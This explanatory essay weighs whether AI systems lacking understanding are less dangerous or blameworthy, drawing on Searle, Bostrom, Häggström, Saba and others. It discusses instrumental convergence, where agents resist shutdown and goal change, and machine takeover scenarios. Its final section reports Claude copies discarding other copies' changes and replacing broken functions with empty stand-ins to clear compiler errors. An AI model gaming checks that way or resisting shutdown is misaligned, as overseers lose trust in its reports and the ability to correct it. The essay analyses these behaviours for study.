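# Does lacking understanding make an AI system less dangerous or less blameworthy?

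## What do understanding, danger and blame mean here?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, then adjust them to follow instructions. Increasingly, developers also connect them to other software so that they can work as agents that search the web, run code, send messages and make payments. Whether a computer program can understand anything is an old question in philosophy. It matters in practice because people commonly conclude that a system that lacks understanding is not dangerous, or that it is not to blame.

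The first inference, that a system without understanding is less dangerous, often comes with slogans such as "just autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots". The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that treating the models as mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse. Lin also points out that "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique that included the harms of synthetic text, so the people who coined it meant it as a warning. The second inference, that such a system is less blameworthy, has more academic origins. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a sceptical camp in the machine ethics literature, which holds that current systems are not moral agents because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) places responsibility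 with designers, deployers, users and institutions instead.

The two inferences start from the same premise, that an AI system lacks understanding, but have little else in common. A rotten footbridge understands nothing and is still dangerous, so the inference to less danger fails without a further premise. One such premise is that a machine could only threaten people if it had desires of its own, as the philosopher John Searle argued in 2014. The inference to less blame holds for the bridge, which nobody blames, but an engineer who skipped the inspection can still be blamed.

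### The Chinese room

Searle also made the best-known argument that programs do not understand. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) disputes that story-reading software from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood stories, as enthusiasts had concluded from its answers. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it drew on a stored representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

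Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he returns answers, and the rule book the program. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and the two sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English stories.

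A computer running the same program has nothing that the man in the room lacks. If he can run the program without understanding Chinese, then running it is not enough to understand Chinese, and the same goes for any other program. Symbols that a machine handles purely by shape have, in Searle's phrase, "only a syntax but no semantics". Searle's conclusion is narrower than often assumed, because he accepted that some machines can think. He regarded the brain as a machine that thinks because of its particular biological powers, and he allowed that an artefact with equivalent powers might think too.

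The most common objection, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that if the man memorised all of it and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block rejected that answer. They argued that the man would not have become the system, and that the result would be more like two minds in one head, with the English speaker unaware of what the Chinese speaker understands. Philosophers still disagree about this after more than forty years.

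For the question of danger, Searle's stipulation that the answers are as good as a native speaker's matters more than whether his argument succeeds. He needs it because his point is that performance can be the same with or without understanding. In a later variation, he supposes that some of the symbols he hands out move a robot's arms and legs, though he doesn't know that they do. Anyone who fully accepts the argument therefore accepts that a lack of understanding need not show in anything a system does, which makes it hard to infer from that lack that the system is harmless.

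### Three senses of "understanding"

The dispute is partly about what "understanding" means. *Conscious understanding* means grasping what words or acts mean in a way that involves experience. Someone who hears the hamburger story and feels some of the customer's annoyance has it. Searle says that a person can have it and that no program has it merely by running. His 1980 paper used the term "intentionality", the property of being about something, and he only later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support the restatement. *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an essay in the Nonzero newsletter, adds that if understanding includes subjective experience by definition, we may never be able to settle whether machines understand.

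*Functional understanding* means having internal states that track facts and guide successful action, whether or not the system experiences anything. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in descriptions in different languages, and reached its strongest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This indicates that the pattern helped produce the output and did not merely accompany it. Beckmann and Queloz treat such patterns as the lowest of three tiers of understanding,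 below a grasp of facts and a grasp of principles, and they accept that the same models also rely on memorised fragments and shallow statistical shortcuts.

The functional definition is broad enough that even a thermostat meets it to a very small degree, though Searle thought that talk of what thermostats "perceive" was only metaphor. This breadth is harmless for predicting what a system will do, because that depends on how many facts the system's states track and how well those states guide its actions.

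*Moral understanding* means grasping why an act is wrong and being able to treat that as a reason not to do it. A nurse shows moral understanding when she reports her own dosing error because it could harm the patient, even though nobody else would ever find it. A colleague who reports the same error only because the software logs everything does the same thing, but the report doesn't show moral understanding.

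That gap between conduct and reasons makes the third sense hard to test. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write marking schemes for 100 moral dilemmas and compared them with schemes by professional philosophers. Three leading models covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers' schemes contained. This is strong evidence that models can identify moral considerations, but weaker evidence of anything deeper, since a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, scored 86.2 per cent on the same measure, above one of the three leaders, while its free-form answers to the dilemmas scored only 53.5. Models may also list a consideration without acting on it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some gave high-minded justifications that did not match their choices. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses an existing term,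 the "facsimile problem", for the underlying worry that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments beneath it.

A system could have one kind of understanding without the others. A dog presumably has experiences, and knows what the sound of the lead means, without grasping why theft is wrong. A program might track facts very well and experience nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could have moral understanding without experience.

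They also disagree about current models. Functional understanding has the best evidence of the three, and Lin holds that the models have a substantial amount of it in bounded domains but lack the experiential kind. On consciousness, VanRullen's *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025) reports views ranging from that of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who holds that language models are already conscious, to theories on which no program on conventional chips ever could be. Conversation with the models will not settle the matter. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the usual outward signs count for less in language models because developers train them to reproduce the patterns of human talk, whereas an animal does not acquire the signs of pain by copying creatures in pain. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls the question of AI consciousness highly contested and maintains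 that the problem of aligning AI systems with human aims needs an answer whether or not the systems are conscious.

### What makes a system dangerous

Danger is how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. It depends on what the system can bring about when given a task (its *capability*), what it tends to do in particular circumstances, however that tendency arose (its *disposition*), and what it can reach through its connections and permissions (its *access*). For example, a customer-service chatbot cannot copy itself to new servers if it has no access to any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses much the same division for scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. It lists relevant capabilities such as deception and planning, which it defines by observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. It calls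 disposition "propensity", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as how often and why systems use a capability.

Danger can be thought of as ability, disposition and access multiplied together, so that if one is near zero, the danger is small. A brilliant system with a bad disposition does little damage if it has no way to affect the world, even through people who read its output. This holds only roughly, because the factors affect each other. For example, a system that is good at breaking into computers can widen its own access. Danger also does not require high intelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a system of limited ability can become highly consequential through wide deployment or a critical role.

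Suppose an agent that handles office tasks does something harmful, such as deleting records it should have kept, once in every 10,000 tasks. Its owner runs it on a million tasks.

1,000,000 tasks × 1/10,000 harmful actions per task = 100 harmful actions

Disposition sets the rate, access sets the number of tasks and what each one touches, and capability affects whether the deletion succeeds and how far the damage spreads. Multiplying the number of harms by how bad each one is gives a measure of danger. If the tasks are independent, the total number of harms will fall between about 80 and 120 in roughly 95% of runs. But real tasks often share a trigger, such as a badly worded instruction that thousands of users copy, and the harms then occur in clusters.

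The same arithmetic explains why testing can mislead. A trial of 1,000 tasks would turn up no harmful action about nine times in ten, and the owner might reasonably think the agent safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating how likely individual queries are to draw out a bad response. They use the highest of those probabilities to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

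Understanding can change the expected number of harms only by changing one of the factors in the calculation. If an agent that understood why the records matter would delete them once in a million tasks, the expected number of harms would fall from 100 to 1. Understanding could also increase the expected harm by making a system better at whatever it does. VanRullen argues similarly that consciousness does not raise the risk by itself, but could lower it if it brought empathy, or accompany a higher risk if advanced abilities turned out to require consciousness. A system's lack of understanding is therefore reassuring only if there is evidence that this lack keeps the rate, the reach or the damage down.

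### Causing harm, being liable and being culpable

The second inference blurs three meanings of "responsible". To *cause* harm is to bring it about, as a storm or a footbridge can. To be *liable* is to be legally required to answer for the harm, by paying compensation or facing a penalty. *Culpability* is how much blame a person deserves for an act. People confuse the three because they often occur together, but they don't always. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure and hits a cyclist has caused an injury but deserves no blame for it. If a delivery driver hits the cyclist while texting, the driver is culpable, and the employer may have to pay even though nobody in the office did anything wrong. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses has caused no wound but is gravely culpable.

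The definitions of most criminal offences include a version of this separation. The *actus reus* is the prohibited act, omission or result, and the *mens rea* is the state of mind the offence requires, such as intent or recklessness.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a civil case Lin recounts, shows how these distinctions apply to AI. An airline's chatbot gave a customer false information, and a tribunal held the airline liable, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility. The tribunal did not need a theory of machine understanding to reach that decision. Proof that the chatbot understood nothing in any of the three senses would at most have cleared the chatbot of blame. The customer would still have received the wrong information, and the airline would still have been responsible for it.

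## If a machine has no desires of its own, can it still turn against people?

People who attack others usually have a motive, and a machine that wants nothing seems to lack one. Searle based an argument on this idea in *What Your Computer Can't Know* (The New York Review of Books, October 2014). He was reviewing two books, including *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more capable than people might escape human control. Searle accepted that computers can fly aircraft, drive cars and win at chess, but he denied that any computer would have a tendency of its own to harm people. His argument is about that tendency and doesn't address what a computer is able to do or what it has access to.

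### Searle's argument from malice

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the central passages. They amount to this:

1. A superintelligent machine would set out on its own to destroy people only if it had a real motive to do so.
2. Only a conscious being can have a real motive.
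3. Computers are not conscious.
4. Therefore no computer will set out on its own to destroy people.

Searle based his claim that computers are not conscious on the Chinese room and on a further point about computation, which New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) reproduces. A person adding two and two is adding whether or not anyone interprets what she does, but the changes in a pocket calculator's circuits count as addition only because people read them that way. Similarly, Searle thought that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of the board, the opponent or anything else.

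The argument covers computers, not every possible machine. Searle did not rule out an artefact with the brain's own causal powers. It would differ from a computer simulation of a brain in the way that an artificial heart, which pumps blood, differs from a computer model of a heart. Such an artefact could be conscious, and it could presumably hate people.

Searle also granted that robots could be "programmed by a conscious mind to kill every recognizable human in sight". The robots would feel no malice, yet they would find people, follow them and kill them. The programmer's malice explains why they started, but it would not make them any better at killing once they were running. So consciousness can matter only to where a harmful goal comes from, and Searle needs to show that such a goal can come only from a person who wants the harm, and not, for instance, from carelessness or an accident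 of training.

Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, observes in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that if people rewrote a computer's instructions to keep it subordinate, it would not know that it was being subjugated and would not object. The argument is attractive because much human rebellion does start from that kind of resentment. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry offers a version that needs no theory of consciousness. Boudry argues that evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations, including a deep impulse to stay alive, whereas the "goals" of software are narrow and depend on context, and a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. This version is the hardest to dismiss because it is a claim about behaviour that evidence could confirm or refute. The point about idle models applies less to agents, which developers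 set to work on long tasks with few further prompts.

### "No will, no evil will"

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever build a machine with general intelligence equal to a human's. Smith drew the moral for safety in an interview, Digital Trends' *Why AI will never rule the world*. Together the book and the interview give this argument:

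1. A computer can reproduce a human capacity only if someone can model that capacity mathematically.
2. Nobody can model the will mathematically.
3. Therefore no computer can have a will.
4. Without a will, a computer cannot have an evil will.
5. Without an evil will, there is nothing to fear from it except what people with evil ends do with it, as with a gun.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue, in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, that a will could not evolve inside computers, because nobody can recreate the conditions of biological evolution or the creatures that went through it. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that neither consciousness nor the will can be modelled.

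Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that a human being is a complex system, whose parts and interactions keep changing in ways that no set of equations captures. They base this argument on a property called ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases at once. As an example of a process that isn't ergodic, they borrow a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances.

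Average across all players: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05 per round

Long-run growth for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round

After 100 rounds, the average across all possible players is about 130 times the stake, because a tiny minority have become very rich. The typical player has about half of one per cent of the stake left. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning involves a comparable mistake about the world. A trained system is guaranteed to perform well only if new cases come from the same distribution as its training data, and human life keeps producing cases that do not.

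If that is right, it gives people a reason to distrust a trained system in unfamiliar conditions. It also doesn't follow that a machine needs a human will to pursue an end. The book's case against general machine intelligence assumes that the only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. But as MIRI's comparison with flight shows, engineers built jets without making them much like birds.

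Landgrebe and Smith also attack the test scores that others cite as evidence of general ability. They report that OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known coding test and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, along with signs that models had memorised some solutions. Memorisation inflates scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that discrediting a test does not show that models lack the ability.

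A machine with no evil will can still be dangerous. In 2012, as MIRI recounts, defective code in the trading software of the firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The software had no evil will, and the people who ran it had no evil ends. A trading accident is a long way from a machine takeover, but anyone who relies on that difference needs a reason other than the lack of a will to rule out a takeover. Landgrebe and Smith argue separately that a machine would at first need to persuade people to help it, and that only a machine with human-level general intelligence could do so. How persuasive a machine can be is a question about capability, which researchers can investigate without a theory of the will.

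Luciano Floridi, then a philosopher at Oxford, wrote the other book that Searle reviewed. In January 2016 he responded in the *Financial Times* to Elon Musk's remark that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, argues as follows, with one premise left unstated:

1. Even the most impressive computers are versions of the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of computation.
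2. A Turing machine has no understanding, no consciousness and no intuitions.
3. Only something with a mental life could come to dominate people (unstated).
4. Therefore Musk is mistaken.

Floridi's own observations count against the unstated premise. He says industrial robots succeed because people build artificial environments around them, and that more and more of the world is being rebuilt this way. In a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that although machines cannot think or know, the pressing problem is what those environments are "gradually enabling them to achieve". If so, a machine's reach can keep growing even if it has no mental life. Floridi says his robot vacuum cleaner will never book itself a holiday with his credit card, but a software agent with his card details could book one today without wanting a holiday.

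### Desires without experience

In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion but denies Searle's conclusion that it rules out a robot uprising. He starts from Searle's admission that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain.

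If Searle is right, such a duplicate of a particular woman experiences nothing. But it must contain structures that play the role beliefs and desires play in her, or it would soon stop behaving as she does. Häggström calls these structures z-beliefs and z-desires, after the "zombies" of philosophy, imaginary beings that act like people but have no inner life. The woman can come to believe that Manchester United will win the league, to want them to win it, or to want to wipe out humanity, so the duplicate can form the corresponding z-belief and z-desires. Searle has to accept this or take back his admission.

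Häggström also offers a chess example for readers who find brain duplicates too exotic. A chess program looks ahead along possible lines of play and scores the position at the end of each line with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers. The program tunes these numbers by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the changes that seem to help it win. Suppose the tuning happens to produce a high score for positions that combine certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file, one of the board's columns. The program will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to, and it will do so even if this tendency is only a z-desire.

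Häggström then applies the point to Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that people will get in its way, so it forms a z-desire to get rid of them. If a chess program can acquire a z-desire about rooks without supervision, Häggström asks, why couldn't a far more capable machine acquire this one?

The brain duplicate shows that Searle's position is unstable. If his claim is about what computers will do, then consciousness must affect behaviour, but he admits in the case of duplicates that it need not. If his claim is only about how to describe what computers do, it gives us no reason to feel safer. The chess program is a weaker logical argument, but it is a real case of tuning producing specific tendencies that nobody wrote down. It doesn't show that such tendencies will be harmful, since doubling the rooks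 serves a goal the programmers chose, and the program can't affect anything beyond the board.

Searle could avoid this problem by withdrawing his admission and holding that some behaviour is impossible without consciousness. VanRullen discusses a similar hypothesis, "conscious supremacy", which holds that non-conscious systems cannot have certain advanced abilities. But then anyone who met a machine with those abilities would have reason to think it conscious, and so capable of real malice.

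Searle also wrote that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour is "irrelevant". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, objects that Searle has this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle was advising someone who wants to build an artificial brain, and his advice is sensible for that purpose. It doesn't help a pedestrian in the path of a driverless car, whose safety depends on how the car behaves.

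People routinely predict what machines will do by treating them as if they had aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. It means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. He contrasted this with predicting a thing's behavior from the laws of physics or from its design. For example, any club player can foresee that a strong chess program will take an undefended queen without tracing the currents in its chips, which nobody could do fast enough to keep up with the game. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires amounts to little more than being reliably predictable in this way. Searle thought that attributing beliefs and desires to computers was only a manner of speaking.

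Whether a machine really has desires makes no difference to a forecast of what it will do. MIRI treats words like "goal" as optional shorthand when applied to Deep Blue, and imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush her. She would want to know which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it meets someone's definition of a chess player.

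The intentional stance works only when a system pursues its ends competently. It would have led an observer to expect Knight Capital's software to make money, and only someone who examined the code could have predicted the loss.

### Goals that arise as means to other goals

The paperclip machine attacks people as a means to something else, not because anyone programmed it to attack. Bostrom had set out the general reasoning two years before Searle's review, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. One, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A brilliant machine could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. Bostrom allows that the thesis might hold even for a system with nothing clearly like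 a belief or a desire.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent might have the task of keeping a company's website running for a year. If someone switches it off in March, it can't repair a fault in June, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though it does not fear death and nobody told it to survive. It has a similar reason to resist changes to its final goal, since an agent with a different goal might let the website fail. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to acquiring resources and eliminating threats, even for a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. He distinguishes such goals from urges, since an agent can pursue a goal without feeling an urge to, as most people do when they file a tax return every year.

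The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom MIRI quotes, argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so there is no reason to expect clever machines to want power. MIRI replies that this holds for final goals but not for intermediate ones. Two machines with unrelated final goals may both need electricity, money and freedom from interference, and people need some of the same things.

Bostrom's reasoning applies to an agent whose goal reaches some way into the future. A program that answers one question and stops gains almost nothing by surviving. The thesis also describes only what is likely across a wide range of goals and situations, so some systems may have goals that give them no such reasons. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and does not predict which goals a given training method will produce. Boudry could therefore accept Bostrom's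 logic and still doubt that much of it applies to the systems built so far, which he thinks have only narrow, short-sighted targets.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes how a machine can cause harm without trying to protect itself. Suppose a system chooses values for a set of variables, but the objective its designers gave it depends on only some of them. The system will often push the remaining variables to extremes, because the objective does not penalize this. For example, a delivery firm's planner might set routes, fuel use and drivers' hours, but have an objective that counts only speed and fuel. A plan that saves one minute by adding three hours to a driver's shift would score as an improvement. The planner would choose it without any hostility toward the driver, because its objective leaves out the driver's exhaustion.

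### Intelligence and consciousness on separate axes

VanRullen quotes a thought experiment from Russell that isolates the role of consciousness. Suppose someone gives you a program and asks whether it threatens humanity. You analyse the code and find that running it will lead to the destruction of the human race. Then you learn that running it will also produce consciousness. Russell says this should not change your prediction at all.

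That must be right if the analysis was complete, because the code and its surroundings determine what will happen. But no analysis of today's large models is complete, so forecasters have to work from partial evidence. If consciousness tended to accompany some other trait, such as empathy, then learning that a system was conscious could help them predict its behaviour, much as knowing a dog's breed can.

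In the May 2026 revision of his paper, VanRullen generalises the point by placing intelligence and consciousness on two separate axes. He adopts a standard definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He argues that, to a first approximation, the risk of human extinction rises with intelligence and does not depend on consciousness. He asks readers to imagine a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious without changing its abilities. It is hard to see how adding experiences to the same system could suddenly cause a catastrophe.

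VanRullen also places current systems low on both axes. Their place on the intelligence axis is the most disputable part, as he acknowledges, but the separation of the axes does not depend on it. A more serious difficulty is that the diagram has no axis for what a system tends to do. He defines existential risk as requiring both the capability to eradicate humanity and the objective, direct or indirect, of doing so. Two equally intelligent systems could have very different objectives, and the argument from missing motives is about that difference. Even if consciousness does not supply the dangerous objective, the question of where it comes from remains open.

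### Hatred, misuse and harmful goals

If Searle is right about consciousness, computers cannot hate, so they also lack the motives that films about robot uprisings rely on heavily, such as revenge, cruelty for its own sake, and resentment at taking orders. But MIRI points out that an invasive species can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, because it only needs to be better at getting the resources both need.

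The sceptics and their critics agree that people's misuse of machines is also a danger, whether or not the machines want anything. Searle grants this when he discusses killer robots, and Smith when he compares machines to guns. Landgrebe and Smith add surveillance by companies, manipulation by social media platforms and state systems of social credit. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) identifies another human failing, the readiness to treat computers as though they had beliefs and desires.

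The replies to Searle establish that a machine without experiences could pursue a harmful goal that no malicious person gave it, but not that developers' current methods produce such goals. Häggström's chess program acquired a harmless preference, Bostrom's paperclip machine is imaginary, and Knight Capital's software had a fault, not a goal. Boudry could concede everything about z-desires and still be right about existing systems. To answer him, critics would need to find trained systems that pursue harmful goals nobody gave them, and that persist in those goals when their circumstances change.

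## Can a system carry out a harmful plan without understanding it?

A harmful goal does little damage if the system that has it cannot carry it out. Some sceptics argue that a machine with no grasp of what is true could not carry out a plan, wherever its goal came from. Searle's argument was about motives, but this one is about capability, so what AI systems have done can count for or against it.

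### Saba's argument

The most explicit version comes from Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, wrote it after the release of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2023. He calls such models a monumental achievement. He then tries to reassure an imaginary Aunt Edna, who has heard on the news that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. He asks her to suppose that a language model can cause harm, and argues that the supposition fails:

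1. To cause harm, the model must devise a plan whose goal is the harm.
2. The plan has subgoals, which the model must reach one after another.
3. Before it moves from one subgoal to the next, the model must know that it has achieved the first.
4. To know that, it must know what is now true that was not true before.
5. A language model cannot decide what is true and what is not.
6. Therefore a language model cannot cause harm.

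A burglar, for instance, has to know that the back door is open before he tries to walk through it. If he couldn't tell, he would never get inside.

Saba supports the fifth line by arguing that language models cannot tell which parts of the text they take in are true. They only multiply and add numbers, so in his view it makes no sense to say that they know anything. He also holds that this weakness comes from how the networks are designed and trained, and that making the models larger will not remove it. Communications of the ACM's *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?* similarly argues that nothing about how these models learn or how people use them suggests that they can do principled reasoning of any kind.

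### Harm without a harmful plan

Saba separates things that are "potentially dangerous" from things that merely cause damage, such as hurricanes, rocks and knives. To be potentially dangerous, a thing must be able to decide on a goal, and Saba says that this takes beliefs, desires and intentions, which language models lack. On that definition, nothing without a mind can be potentially dangerous, whether or not it can carry out a harmful plan.

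Saba chose this definition because he wanted to address people's fear of AI's intelligence, not the fear of accidents. But the definition cannot support his closing assurance to Aunt Edna that language models "can never be harmful". Someone deciding whether to leave town before a hurricane needs to know how likely the damage is and how bad it would be, and the hurricane's lack of intentions doesn't help her decide. Saba does allow that people may come to harm by trusting what the models tell them, though he attributes this to gullibility.

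Without the special definition, the claim that harm needs a plan is false. Knight Capital's trading software lost $440 million without any plan to lose money. Saba's first line covers only plans whose goal is harm, but a plan can also cause harm without aiming at it, as when the delivery planner saves a minute by exhausting a driver.

These examples don't refute a narrower version of his argument. Some of the worst harms, such as taking control of a company's network and keeping it, require many steps in the right order, and a system is unlikely to complete them all by accident. If a system without knowledge always got stuck between steps, it couldn't do much of what people fear.

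### Checks in place of knowledge

A washing machine starts to spin only after a pressure switch shows that the water has drained. It moves from one subgoal to the next at the right moment, though nobody thinks it knows that the water is gone. Saba could fairly reply that engineers devised the sequence, but the example still shows that a system can move to the next subgoal without knowing that it has achieved the last one. It needs only a signal that depends on whether it has achieved the current subgoal, and a mechanism that responds to that signal.

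A language model answering from memory often has no such signal. Its training favours likely text, which may be false, and current models still guess at facts they do not have. When an agent runs a command, however, the model receives the result as text and continues from there. If it tries a password, the website returns either a welcome page or a refusal. The agent only has to respond differently to the two pages, and it can do that without being able to tell truth from falsehood in general. Saba described the models as passive, which was reasonable for the chatbots of the time but does not fit agents.

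Simple arithmetic shows how much difference a check can make. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. If it never checks its work, its chance of completing the plan is tiny:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012, or about 1 per cent

Now suppose that a reliable check follows every step and the agent can make up to five attempts at each.

Chance of getting through one step: 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.99968

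Chance of getting through all 20: 0.99968²⁰ ≈ 0.994, or about 99 per cent

The agent is no better at any single step than before. The calculation also generously assumes that each attempt is independent of the last, that the agent can undo its failures, and that nobody notices them. A model that misreads a task may misread it the same way five times, and a website may lock an account after three wrong passwords. The check must also be reliable, because wrongly passing one in ten faulty steps would lower the chance of completing the plan from 99 per cent to about 61.

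So a system that knows nothing in Saba's sense may still complete a long plan if it gets good feedback and can try again after failing. These conditions hold only in some fields. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out within seconds whether an attempt has worked, while someone trying to turn a country against its government may wait years and still not be sure what caused the result.

### Crows and rabbits

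Landgrebe and Smith go further in an essay on the writer Sam Harris, who expects machine superintelligence. They say that nobody will ever reproduce even the intelligence of crows or rabbits in a computer. Following the philosopher Max Scheler, who wrote in the 1920s, they define intelligence as a capacity to adapt to new situations. It can appear suddenly, and it produces actions that serve the creature's goals. Those actions must be new to the creature and not learned through training or trial and error. A crow that bends a wire into a hook the first time it needs one would qualify. Animals use this capacity only for instinctive ends such as survival, while people can also plan for places where nothing lives, such as outer space.

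Landgrebe and Smith argue that an algorithm can at best approximate some of what a living system produces. No instrument can follow the brain's chemistry at the level of atoms and ions, they say, and even if one could, the chemical events differ so much between individuals that there would be no general laws to turn into a program. They give machine translation as an example of such an approximation and accept that its results are useful.

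It is unclear what this predicts. As a definition of intelligence, it predicts nothing about behaviour, because a trained system has learned from prior experience and therefore fails the test whatever it does. By that definition, a machine that could outwit every security team in the world could still be less intelligent than a rabbit. As a forecast, it implies that AI systems will do well where the world follows stable patterns and badly where it does not. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems", such as toasters and car radios, whose behaviour people can predict from logic and the laws of physics, from complex systems, such as people, the weather and the stock market.

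Ordinary software is much more like a toaster than like the weather, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect AI systems to fail at writing programs or breaking into them. Banks, hospitals and power companies all run on software, so this is a large gap in any reassurance the theory offers.

### Long tasks in 2026

In May 2026, copies of Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

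As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One would write a piece of code, two others would check it for faults, and a fourth would make the corrections. None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, produced about 16,000 error messages, and the copies worked through them as a list of tasks. They then moved on to Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually every test passed. The software developer Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his own computer. He concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

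This is very close to what Saba thought a language model could not do. The copies moved from one subgoal to the next when the compiler or the tests showed that they could. But the plan was largely Sumner's. He chose the order of the work, watched the output for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

About two minutes into the full translation, several copies began running commands that shelve or discard unfinished changes, which disrupted the others' work. No copy had a plan to do damage. Later, when told to get the code to compile, copies replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which removed the error messages without fixing the functions. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours. A check can substitute for knowledge only to the extent that passing it requires doing the job.

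The finished version also had 19 known faults that the original did not, which is a small number for half a million lines of code. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the translation kept an instruction inside a line meant to catch programming mistakes. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the instruction disappeared too. A system that matches symbols by their shape, as Searle did in his room, would be expected to make such mistakes, but a tired human translator could also make them.

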